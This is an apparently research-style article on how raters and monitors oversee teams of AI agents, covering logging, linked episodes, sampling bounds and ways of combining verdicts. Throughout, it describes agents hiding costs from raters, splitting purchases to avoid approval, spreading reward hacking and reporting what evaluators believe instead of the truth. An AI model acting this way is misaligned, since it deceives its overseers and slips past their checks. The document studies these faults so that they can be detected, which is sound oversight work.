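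In the same way, agents can shift work to where raters don't see it, even when no rule is involved. Suppose A can check whether the laptops fit the office's docking stations before ordering them. If it doesn't check, the IT staff spend an average of 12 minutes per order finding adapters. The raters see the agents' working time but not the IT staff's, and they assume that an order causes no work elsewhere.

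| | Minutes the raters see | Minutes nobody rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checks first | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A doesn't check | 15 | 12 | 27 |

Raters who value speed will prefer the orders that take the company 7 minutes longer. This is deceptive inflation by the definition above, although the name fits poorly because A hasn't lied and may not know about the adapters. Training still reinforces skipping the check, because A scored better in practice runs where it happened to skip it.

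Giving the extra work to an agent with its own rater could make matters worse. If Agent D finds the adapters, D's rater sees D solve someone's problem quickly and politely, and gives D a good score. The team then earns points both for causing the problem and for fixing it. Overjustification can also spread between agents. If C asks A and B to confirm every bill before paying it, C's rater sees a careful agent, while A and B lose time answering the same questions again.

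Developers already train agents on mixtures of individual and team scores. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes two agents, one that writes a program and one that writes tests for it. The tester's individual reward is the share of its tests that a known-correct program passes. On its own, this would give full reward to tests so easy that every program passes them. The team's reward depends on how well the finished program does on a separate set of trusted tests. It discourages easy tests only if they lead to worse programs and the team's reward has enough weight. Dividing a team's reward among its agents is a separate problem.

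An agent can help bad habits spread without having learned any itself. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies agents that learned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Orchestrators sometimes favoured these agents when handing out work, without adopting the strategy themselves. The strategy also passed to other agents through code and shared memory, even from small models to stronger ones. So if raters who see only part of the work reward a fault in one agent, that fault may affect much more of the team's work.

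### Modelling what the rater believed

In the installation example, the reward model goes wrong because it attaches the score of $-2$ to the hidden failure that actually happened. The rater couldn't tell whether there had been a hidden failure or an early stop, and gave a score that averaged over the two as equally likely. Lang and colleagues propose building the rater's beliefs into the training of the reward model, so that the score can be treated as information about both possibilities.

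The researchers tested ordinary RLHF and the corrected method on four versions of the CUDA and NumPy tasks. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine which policy was best. The experiments were also very small and used a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers had specified themselves.

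Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, and it is worth 11 points either way. A rater who thinks the two cases are equally likely gives the log their average value, which is 11. The average would also be 11 if success were worth 111 points with error messages off and $-89$ with them on. All the rater's comparisons would come out the same, so no amount of feedback can rule out these values. A reward model that learned them would train the agent to switch off error messages every time.

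In mathematical terms, let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each possible view and a column for each possible run. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by a list of values for the runs gives the rater's scores. The ambiguity consists of every change $G'$ to the values for which

$$\mathbf{B}\,G' = 0$$

and which could also come from changing the rewards for the individual states that make up a run. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the real values up to a constant, and small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result.

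In the NumPy task, the rater can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but the value of each can still be determined. The value of skipping NumPy and stopping after Python can be worked out from other logs that have only one explanation. The ambiguous log's value is an average over the two possibilities, so removing the skipped installation's share leaves the value of a quiet success.

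### Faults that raters sometimes notice

Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features, such as "the code is valid" or "the code has a security hole", with a number for how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. They use features because a person reading a log with thousands of lines doesn't assign a probability to every possible history of the computer. The value of a run is the sum of its features' values, each weighted by how strongly that feature is actually present.

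Suppose a rater gives 2 points to a piece of valid code and overlooks a security hole in it. If the rater never notices a hole in any other code, their scores contain no information about security, and a reward model that rewards security holes fits the feedback perfectly. Now suppose the rater spots a hole in another piece of valid code and gives it $-3$. The difference shows that a hole lowers the score by 5 points, so the learning system can correct the first score from 2 to $-3$ even though the rater never noticed the first hole. To do this, the system must be able to find that hole without help and identify that the rater missed it.

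In a team of agents, one such feature could be "someone split this purchase to avoid approval". If every rater sees only one agent, no rater believes they are looking at a split purchase, so the scores can't show how bad one is. Showing a few raters some purchases in full might be enough, but the learning system would then have to recognise split purchases in the complete records of cases where raters had seen only fragments. Nobody has tested this on a team of agents.

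Someone also has to find out what the raters believed. Lang and Forré prove that an inexact model of the rater is good enough if it can represent everything the true model could and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest getting the features from the internal workings of a capable AI model. To estimate what the rater noticed, one could tell the same AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. This is also untested, and they warn that a model that imitates a person's answers may not share their blind spots internally.

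For cases where the rater only lacked some of the records, the paper proposes the simpler method of training the reward model on what the rater saw, then applying it to the full record. If a rater read only A's transcript, the reward model would be trained without the other transcripts. It would then have to judge a whole team's record after learning from single transcripts, which would be difficult.

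Raters could also ask the agent what happened. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a limit on this for agents that learn to answer from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent, in the paper's sense, learns to report what the evaluator would believe instead of the truth. For example, if raters always took a silent log to mean that the agent had stopped early, the agent would learn to say that it had.

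Seeing all of the work doesn't remove every error either. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people mispredict what will happen after they give their rating. A rater could read every message about the laptops and still not foresee that the machines will be too slow for next year's software.

Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify the rater's possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical when agents write free text. They instead train a second model, a monitor, to read the agent's full record and point out deception. A separate model checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses points for the claims this checking model confirms. With small models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 15.3% on search tasks and 39.8% on shopping tasks, counting only tasks completed without deception. In theory, it works if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving and the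 checking model's errors are small enough. The monitor also needs the full record, which for a team means every agent's record and everything passed between them.

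## Choosing what to record and what to read

Before anyone can rate a team of agents, someone has to collect its records, put them in order and decide which parts the raters will read. Mistakes at this stage affect every later rating.

### What to record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, such as the task, the tools it may use and any standing instructions. Execution covers the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, including error messages. The outputs are the finished work, its grade and the rubric used to grade it. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because they come from several places.

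Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. When they compared the agents' logs with the full instructions and the expected answers, they found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. A rater who saw only the agents' actions would have blamed the agents for failing the faulty tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

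A team needs all of this for every agent, plus whatever passes between the agents: messages, the orchestrator's instructions, reads and writes of shared files, and changes to shared resources such as a budget. Reads are easy to forget, but in the AI Village case raters would need them to see which agents found the empty contact-list file and might have been misled, since a log of writes would show only which agent created it. The log should also keep the version of the file that each agent read, because it may have changed afterwards.

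Operating systems can log which files agents read and write, so companies don't have to rely on the agents' own reports. *Minos* (2026), a paper on tracing cyberattacks, describes how to turn such logs into a graph of programs and files. Records can also be changed afterwards, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 71 works, found few that reported any way of detecting tampering. If the agents belong to several companies, no single company can switch on all the logging, so the companies would have to agree on it beforehand.

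### Putting the records on one timeline

The result of all this logging is a pile of separate records. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute that turns such a pile into a report a person can navigate. It works in five stages:

1. Ingest. The software loads the logs and numbers every output by a model, called a turn, in one sequence.
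2. Select. The user picks a task and one or more attempts at it.
3. Scan. Programs called scanners extract information from the transcripts.
4. Store. The software saves the results in tables.
5. Render. It builds a report with a timeline, in which each label or event links back to its place in the transcript.

Structural scanners copy or calculate facts from the logs, such as how many tokens each turn used or when a human operator sent a message. Judged scanners use an AI reader (a model that searches, labels or summarises transcripts for people) to classify what the agent was doing. The user writes the categories and their definitions, ideally with help from experts, and can reuse them for every run of the same kind of task.

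At the select stage, Transect takes the earliest successful attempt unless the user chooses one. This default is reasonable for studying how an agent succeeded, but anyone estimating how often agents misbehave needs to include failed attempts.

The timeline shows the order of turns in the logs, not clock time. It may place a sub-agent's work after the event that launched it, even if other agents were working at the same moment. So raters can't tell from the timeline whether B knew about A's laptop order when B placed its own.

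### Linking actions that depend on each other

To find out what B knew, a rater needs links between actions. A linked episode is a set of actions by different agents, connected by messages, shared files or shared resources, that a rater reads as one unit. Building one for the laptops means starting from A's order and following its connections back to the orchestrator's instructions and the original request, across to any other order that came from the same request, and forward to C's payment.

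Some links are more certain than others. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels each link by the evidence for it. An observed link appears in the ordinary log, a declared link comes from extra logging, and an inferred link rests on an assumption, such as that every step used all the steps before it. Even an observed link shows only that two steps touched the same thing. An agent may open a file and ignore it. It may also act on information that doesn't justify the action, such as a false item in its memory, an example given by Wang and colleagues.

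Zhao tested whether observed links help predict which runs fail, using six collections of agent runs and four summary measures, such as the length of the longest chain of links. Zhao compared the real links with rewired ones, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones. The real links predicted failure no better than the rewired ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average difference was −0.0003. The test was narrow, because the rewiring could not change two of the four measures. A human reader also looks at what a link connects, which the four measures leave out. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a tangled graph as a sign of trouble in itself.

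Someone also has to decide how far to follow the links. If every payment from the company's bank account belongs to the same episode, the episode contains every purchase the company ever made. If only direct messages between A and B count, their orders fall into separate episodes and raters can't see that the purchase was split. The right choice depends on which fault the raters are looking for. Checking a limit on single purchases requires linking orders that came from the same request, while checking a monthly limit for each team requires linking all of a team's orders in a month. One order can belong to both kinds of episode.

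A well-chosen episode may still be long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) organises an agent's records around its claims, linking each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, while keeping the original records available. A rater could start with an agent's claim that "no approval was needed" and go straight to the evidence for it.

### An agent team writes a research paper

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to write a machine-learning paper. Its brief was based on an unpublished paper by human researchers. The agent launched 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator, who was available to fix practical problems. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work, so a rater who read only the orchestrator's transcript would have missed most of what happened.

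To see how the agents worked together, the researchers added a structural scanner that recorded when one session (a separately logged conversation or task) accessed a file that a different session had written to earlier. It produced 922 records across 131 sessions. Two-thirds of them concerned the manuscript folder, and 102 concerned the draft of the experiments section. A reviewer with only an hour could reasonably start with those 102.

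One of these links shows a sub-agent opening a review of the paper after receiving instructions to fix five major and four minor problems. The rater can see the instructions and the file access together, but has to read the later edits to learn whether the sub-agent fixed anything.

The researchers also tried to label the purpose of each access. They labelled 150 records with fixed rules and 214 with an AI reader, but the purpose of the other 558, about 60%, stayed unclear. The scanner had also missed some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and direct messages, so some exchanges between agents were never recorded. Pilditch and colleagues recommend logging file versions, what each read returned, and what each sub-agent sent back.

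Another scanner labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs by research activity. It labelled only two "hypothesising" and none "analysis design". The agent may have rarely come up with ideas, or it may have done so during other work and the scanner, which allowed one main label per output, recorded the other work. The timeline doesn't show which explanation is right, but a reviewer can use it to choose which outputs to read.

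### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

The AI reader labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, and all five research-activity labels agreed for 474 of them (81.7%). This agreement rate measures only how repeatable the labels are.

Five passes by one model share the same definitions, excerpts and blind spots, so they are not five independent judgments. An AI reader that sees only Agent A's transcript can miss a split purchase all five times, as would extra human raters who saw only that transcript. If the right category is missing from the list, the model may also choose the same wrong one on every pass.

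Transect warns users when average agreement between passes is below 80% or above 95%. One of its checks replaces the category names with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If many labels change, and more change than between ordinary passes, the AI reader may have been responding to the names. Passing this check doesn't show that the labels are correct. To test that, the researchers would need to compare them with something external, such as labels from experts who haven't seen the AI reader's answers.

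*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for an AI reader that looked for leaked answers. Its repeated runs scored 0.74 for agreement with each other but only 0.50 for agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers acknowledge that the graders may have missed some leaks too.

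### Sampling transcripts or linked episodes

People can usually read only a small part of the record, however good the labels are. Choosing which parts to sample matters as much as the amount they read.

A rater can see the sales team's breach of its monthly limit only by reading both A's and B's transcripts. If the company reads 5% of transcripts at random, the chance that it reads both is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, or 0.25%. If it groups the transcripts into linked episodes and reads 5% of those, the chance is 5%.

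| Transcripts needed to see the fault | Reading 5% of transcripts | Reading 5% of linked episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 5% |

With 400 such breaches a year, raters who read a random 5% of transcripts would find one on average, while raters who read a random 5% of episodes would find 20. The amount of reading is the same if every transcript belongs to exactly one pair, because 5% of the pairs then contain 5% of the transcripts. Raters who sample single transcripts would read at least one of the two halves for 9.75% of breaches, but each half looks like an ordinary order.

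The company should fix the sample before anyone starts reading. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in multi-agent systems, sampled 100 records from eleven groups, nine or ten from each, so that no one type of system dominated. The researchers locked the list before the audit and replaced nothing. This prevents raters from swapping a long, garbled episode for an easier one, which matters because garbled episodes may well be where the agents went wrong. The auditor, an AI agent, repeatedly found that one agent's error or uncertainty got lost when it handed over its work, and the next agent treated the result as established fact. A rater would usually need to see both sides of the handover to notice this.

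### What 300 clean episodes show

Suppose raters read 300 linked episodes, chosen at random, and find no faults. If a share $p$ of all episodes contain a fault, the chance of drawing $n$ without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 episodes the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of samples this large would be clean. The shortcut $3/n$ is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors use it when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect before trusting a count of zero.

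The same advice applies to agents. Let $d$ be the chance that a rater notices a fault in an episode they read, and $c$ the chance that the linking kept all the parts of the fault in one episode. The bound then becomes roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,c\,d}$$

If raters notice 80% of faults and the links are right for 70% of them, 300 clean episodes rule out only fault rates above about 1.8%. For a kind of fault that raters never recognise, $d$ is zero, and no number of clean episodes can bound the rate. Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if readers catch every fault, about 75 if they catch 80%, and about 120 if they catch half. They assumed that someone double-checks every reported fault, so that false alarms don't count.

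$d$ is hard to measure. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring it takes about 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten has a fault, somebody must read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. Planting artificial faults is quicker, but the ones their AI readers caught most reliably were much less realistic.

Clustered faults can also make the calculation wrong. If the company draws each of the 300 episodes separately from the whole year, clustering doesn't affect the bound for that year. But suppose it saves effort by picking ten days at random and reading 30 episodes from each. If the faults all happen on a few bad days, perhaps just before a budget deadline, the company has in effect sampled only ten days, and it can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of days were bad. Clusters are likely when the agents are copies of one model, as in the example of the overloaded job queue.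 The company also can't infer much about next month from a clean sample if it changes the model.

Even a valid upper bound of 1% on the fault rate allows up to 100 faults in 10,000 episodes. If just one of the 10,000 was a disaster, a random sample of 300 had only a 3% chance of including it.

### Random or risk-based selection

Raters can find more faults by reading the episodes that look most suspicious. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this approach, although on translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. It ranked 46,479 items by risk and had a panel of AI models check 3,000 of them. The panel found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest items, compared with between 1.4% and 4.6% in the other groups.

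Checking the riskiest 500 items found 140 major errors, while 500 random items would have contained about 15. But the researchers estimate that there were about 1,363 major errors in all, so a reviewer who read only the riskiest 500 would miss roughly 90% of them.

Risk-based selection also inflates the raw error rate. Of the 3,000 checked items, 6.9% had major errors, but the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%, because it weights each checked item by the number of items it represents. The panel checked all of the 500 riskiest items, so each of those counts once. It checked 500 of the roughly 9,300 items in the lowest-risk fifth, so each of those counts about 19 times.

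*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows that this kind of estimate can stay unbiased even if the AI readers that guide the selection are biased. The method needs human labels for the sampled items and a known, nonzero chance of selection for every item. A company that reads only flagged episodes fails this condition because unflagged episodes have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that people also check some of the transcripts that the AI reader did not flag. The company shouldn't check too few, though, because if raters read 100 of 9,500 unflagged episodes, each fault they find adds 95 to the estimated total.

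The signs of a risky run are different for a team of agents. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit an error or a step limit, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, all of which are visible in a single transcript. To find joint faults, it is better to look at handovers, files that many agents have edited, and sets of payments that are each just below a limit and trace back to one request. They also suggest reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment, which often saves time with a lone agent. With a team, it makes more sense to follow the links between transcripts, because the important context may be in another agent's transcript.

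A company that wants both to know its fault rate and to catch faults should split its raters' time between random and suspicious episodes. If it also trains on the ratings, it has another reason to read suspicious episodes, because a reward model can't learn how bad a fault is from raters who never notice it, as the security hole example showed.

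## Dividing the judgement among raters and combining their verdicts

A linked episode may still be too long for one rater, or require more expertise than one person has. The company must then split the episode between several raters and combine their answers into one verdict. A bad split can leave every rater without the facts that reveal a fault, and even if a rater notices one, a bad way of combining the answers can leave it out of the verdict.

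### By agent, by interaction or by question

The simplest division gives each rater one agent. The rater reads a single transcript in order, and the company can match raters to the work, so that a programmer judges the agent that writes code. In the laptop case, the company needs a fourth rater for the orchestrator, and even then the verdict may be wrong. Suppose A and B looked up the prices themselves and never passed them on to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's rater knows that both orders came from one request, but not what they cost. C's rater sees two bills totalling $12,000 without knowing that they belong together. Together the raters have all the facts they need, but each can honestly answer that their agent did nothing wrong.

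A company can instead assign each rater something that the agents share, such as the bank account, a folder or the handovers between the orchestrator and its sub-agents. The rater reads everything that involves it, whichever agent was responsible. The rater for the bank account sees two $6,000 payments to the same supplier and has good reason to query them. The rater for the handovers sees one request become two orders, and can add up the prices if the sub-agents reported them back. This division suits faults in which agents interfere with each other, such as paying a bill twice or overwriting each other's files. But four agents form six pairs and 20 agents form 190, so someone has to decide which interactions to have rated. This division also leaves no rater to judge an agent's own choices, such as whether A chose a decent laptop.

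The third option is to divide by question. One rater checks whether each order was within the limit, another whether the orders were unrelated, and another whether a person approved them. Each may look in any transcript, but only for what bears on their own question. The rater who asks whether the orders were unrelated will follow them back to the orchestrator's instructions and find the split. Some reading gets duplicated, because several raters may open the same transcript. A more serious weakness is that someone has to think of the questions beforehand. If the agents sent the laptops to the wrong office, none of the three answers would reveal it. A sensible company might use questions for the rules it already has, and keep a rater on the busiest shared resources to look for faults that nobody thought to ask about. (It could also cut a long run into periods, which raises different problems.)

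Sometimes no rater can answer a question, but several can each rule out a possible answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this kind of judgement in a protocol for multiple-choice problems. Each problem goes to a randomly chosen specialist who is responsible for one of the options and can often say only that this option is wrong.

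Such answers can still measure how often an AI system is right. Suppose the system picks a wrong option out of four. A specialist who rules out one of the three wrong options at random will rule out the system's pick a third of the time. So if specialists rule out the system's pick in 10% of problems, the system is wrong in about 30%, but nobody knows which problems make up the other 20%. An estimated error rate may be enough to compare two systems, but a company that wants to know whether its agents broke a rule on a particular occasion needs a verdict on that case.

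### Judging agents against written duties

Dividing the judgement by agent works better if the company writes down what each agent must do. Raters then judge each agent against its own duties. Another rater, who needn't read any transcripts, judges whether the goal is safe if every agent does its duty. Engineers can verify large programs in the same way, by proving that each part meets its specification and that the specifications together give the right result.

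Suppose the company writes that A and B must never place an order above $10,000, and that C must pay only bills that match an order. The rater who checks the duties should reject this list. A and B could each order $6,000 of laptops for the same request, and all three agents would have done their duty. The company learns this before any agent has spent anything. It then writes a better list:

1. The orchestrator gives every request a number and passes the number on with each part of the work.
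2. A and B put the number on their orders.
3. C adds up all the bills with the same number, and asks a person before the total goes above $10,000.

If every agent follows this list, no request can cost more than $10,000 without approval. The list also lets C's rater tell whether a purchase was split, because C's two bills now carry one number if it was and two if it wasn't. Similarly, if the robots with the table have a duty to pass on the left, two raters who never speak to each other can check that both robots did so, and their combined answers show that the table got through.

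If all the agents do their duty, the rule is guaranteed to be kept, but an agent that neglects its duty may do no harm, for instance if it leaves the number off an order for a $50 cable. Someone still has to check what the lapse led to. Agents can also do their duties and still defeat the purpose of the rule. For example, a sales manager who splits one purchase into two requests will get two numbers. For open-ended work, such as writing a research paper, nobody can list duties that would guarantee a good result.

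### Factored cognition and recursive reward modelling

In the late 2010s, before today's teams of agents, the research organisation Ought studied whether people who each work briefly on one piece of a hard problem, with little knowledge of the rest, can together solve what none of them could solve alone in that time. Ought called this approach factored cognition. The difficulty is that whoever splits the problem has to give each person the right context.

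Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to training. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take a person too long, so separate AI systems help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People train each helper with ordinary feedback, because judging a plot summary is easier than judging a novel. If a helper's own task is too hard to judge, other helpers assist with that judgement, which makes the method recursive. This divides the judgement by question, with AI systems gathering the answers and a person giving the final verdict.

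### Averages, vetoes and logical rules

Suppose the raters for A, B and C each give their agent 9 out of 10, and the rater for the orchestrator gives it 2 for splitting a request. The average is 7.25, which passes if the pass mark is 7. With an average, good work in one place makes up for bad work in another. That makes sense for ten replies to ten customers, but not here, because good bookkeeping doesn't make up for breaking a spending limit.

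A veto rejects the run if any rater objects. It would catch the split purchase, but it is very sensitive to raters' mistakes. Suppose ten raters each answer a different question and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So four in ten faultless runs will receive at least one mistaken objection. If one run in a hundred has a fault, the company will reject about 407 of every 1,000 runs, and only about 10 of those will be faulty.

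Asking a second rater to confirm each objection helps greatly. In the table below, each faulty run has exactly one fault, which falls under one rater's question, and the second rater is also right 95% of the time.

| Rule | Good runs rejected, out of 990 | Faulty runs rejected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection rejects the run | 397 | about 10 |
| A second rater must confirm the objection | 24 | about 9 |

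The extra work is small, because good runs produce only one false objection per two runs on average. But the company now misses about one fault in ten, since both raters have to recognise it.

A logical rule states how the raters' answers determine the verdict. For the two laptop orders, the logical rule could be that the agents followed the spending rule if a person approved the purchase, or if each order was within the limit and the orders were unrelated. If the orders were related but a manager had approved the $12,000 purchase, the run would pass under this rule, whereas a veto by the rater who checks for related orders would wrongly fail it. Writing such a rule takes more thought than counting objections, and it only works when the company can say exactly what its policy requires.

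### When raters share their mistakes

The figure of 60% assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes make it more likely that all ten raters are right. The chance of this is 50% if no two raters ever make a mistake on the same run, and 95% if they always make their mistakes together.

Shared mistakes are harmful when a company relies on raters to correct each other. If three raters answer the same question and the majority decides, independent raters who are each right 95% of the time will reach the right answer 99.3% of the time. Three raters who share all their mistakes will reach it 95% of the time, no more often than one rater alone. Similarly, a second rater asked to confirm objections won't catch the mistakes he shares with the first. Raters who work from the same instructions are especially likely to share mistakes. If the instructions tell them to check that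 no order exceeds $10,000, but don't explain what counts as one purchase, every rater will approve a larger purchase that the agents split into smaller orders.

Raters can also all reach the same wrong verdict when each reasons correctly from partial, overlapping evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't, so each votes guilty. A rule that treats the three votes as independent also returns a guilty verdict. If the three people had pooled what they knew, they would have found three reasons to acquit and only two to convict.

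### Majorities that contradict each other

Even raters who have seen the same evidence can produce a nonsensical verdict when a company counts their votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with three judges deciding a breach-of-contract case, and the example works equally well for laptops.

Suppose B's laptops came with a service contract and no person approved either order. Three raters read the whole episode and answer three questions. They all agree that the agents kept the rule only if every order was within its limit and the orders were unrelated. Rater 1 thinks the orders came from the same request. Rater 2 thinks they didn't, but counts the service contract as part of B's order, which puts that order over $10,000. Rater 3 sees no problem.

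| | Was every order within its limit? | Were the orders unrelated? | Did the agents keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts that every order was within its limit and that the orders were unrelated, while rejecting the conclusion that follows. This happens because different raters make up the majority on each question, and only Rater 3 belongs to both of the majorities that said yes. List and Pettit also describe a vote among employees on giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Every employee rejects giving up the rise, yet a majority accepts each of the three claims that would justify it, because each employee doubts a different one.

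A cleverer way of counting won't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of answers from raters who are individually consistent.
- It gives every rater the same weight.
- It decides every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers, including everything that follows from them.

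The company has to give up one of them. It could give up equal weight and let a senior rater decide, or it could require a larger majority and accept that some cases will have no answer. With $k$ statements to vote on, requiring more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes guarantees that the accepted statements never contradict each other. For three statements that means more than two-thirds, so the three raters above would have to be unanimous, and they would accept nothing. This would be awkward in a court, but a company can pass the case to someone with more time.

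Another solution is for the raters to vote only on the parts and for the company to deduce the verdict from the results. With the votes in the table, this method would clear the agents, whereas a vote on the verdict would condemn them. To see which method is more accurate, suppose that each of three raters has an 80% chance of being right about each part, independently of everything else.

| | Correctly clears separate purchases | Correctly condemns a split purchase |
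|---|---|---|
| Vote on the parts, then deduce | 80% | 91% |
| Vote on the verdict | 70% | 93% |

A single rater clears an honest purchase only if they get both parts right, which happens 64% of the time. Voting on the parts does better because the other raters can outvote one rater's mistake about a part before it affects the verdict. Voting on the verdict catches slightly more split purchases, but it doesn't show the company which part the agents got wrong, and anyone who wants to correct the agents needs to know that.

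If different raters answer each question, nobody votes on the verdict, so the contradiction never appears, though the raters may still disagree. Two of the three people above thought the agents had broken the rule, but a company that asked only about the parts would never have learned this.

### Why discussion may not help

Forty years of experiments give reasons to doubt that raters would work all this out by talking. To see that the agents had split a purchase, the group would need the orchestrator's rater to mention the single request and C's rater to mention the total.

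The best known of them, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although they could have assembled the full list by talking and the instructions had warned them that others might have different information.

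Discussion often made things worse. In one version of the experiment, the facts that each student received favoured B. Before the discussion, 61% of the students preferred B, and afterwards 75% did. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all had at least two members who favoured A at the start.

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already think, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact known to one has a 30% chance. Psychologists call these tasks hidden profiles, because no member alone can see the best option's full profile. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis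 of 65 such studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which participants were paid and all given the same preferences, and most groups still chose the inferior option.

A facilitator who draws out quiet members may get a group to share more information without improving its decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator that kept track of the arguments and prompted people who had said little. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and every member contributed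 something new in 61% of them, compared with 39%. But they chose the best city only 23% of the time, against 31% for groups with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI-assisted groups had counted the points they had mentioned for and against each city, 63% would have chosen the best one.

People also fail to use facts that have been shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates. Instead of holding a live discussion, participants then read the record of one in which all the facts came out. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. Once people have formed an opinion from part of the evidence, it seems to affect how they interpret the rest.

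The laptop case has the structure of a hidden profile. Most of what the raters see (ordinary orders, matching bills, laptops delivered) suggests that everything is fine, and the decisive fact is in one transcript. The experiments suggest that raters should write down the facts (the amount, the supplier, the request and who approved it) before they give verdicts, and that someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion should then weigh all the facts together, much as the students did in the groups where 83% chose the best candidate. Psychologists design hidden profiles so that the widely known facts mislead, so their results show what can go wrong in such cases but not how often a company's raters will face one.

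### Groups of agents fail in a similar way

Agents have the same difficulty, so raters reading a team's transcripts can look for a decisive fact that one agent knew and the others never heard, or heard and ignored. Anthropic ran its own version in August 2026, with groups of four agents choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

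Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups with the information divided among their members were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks also differed between group sizes.

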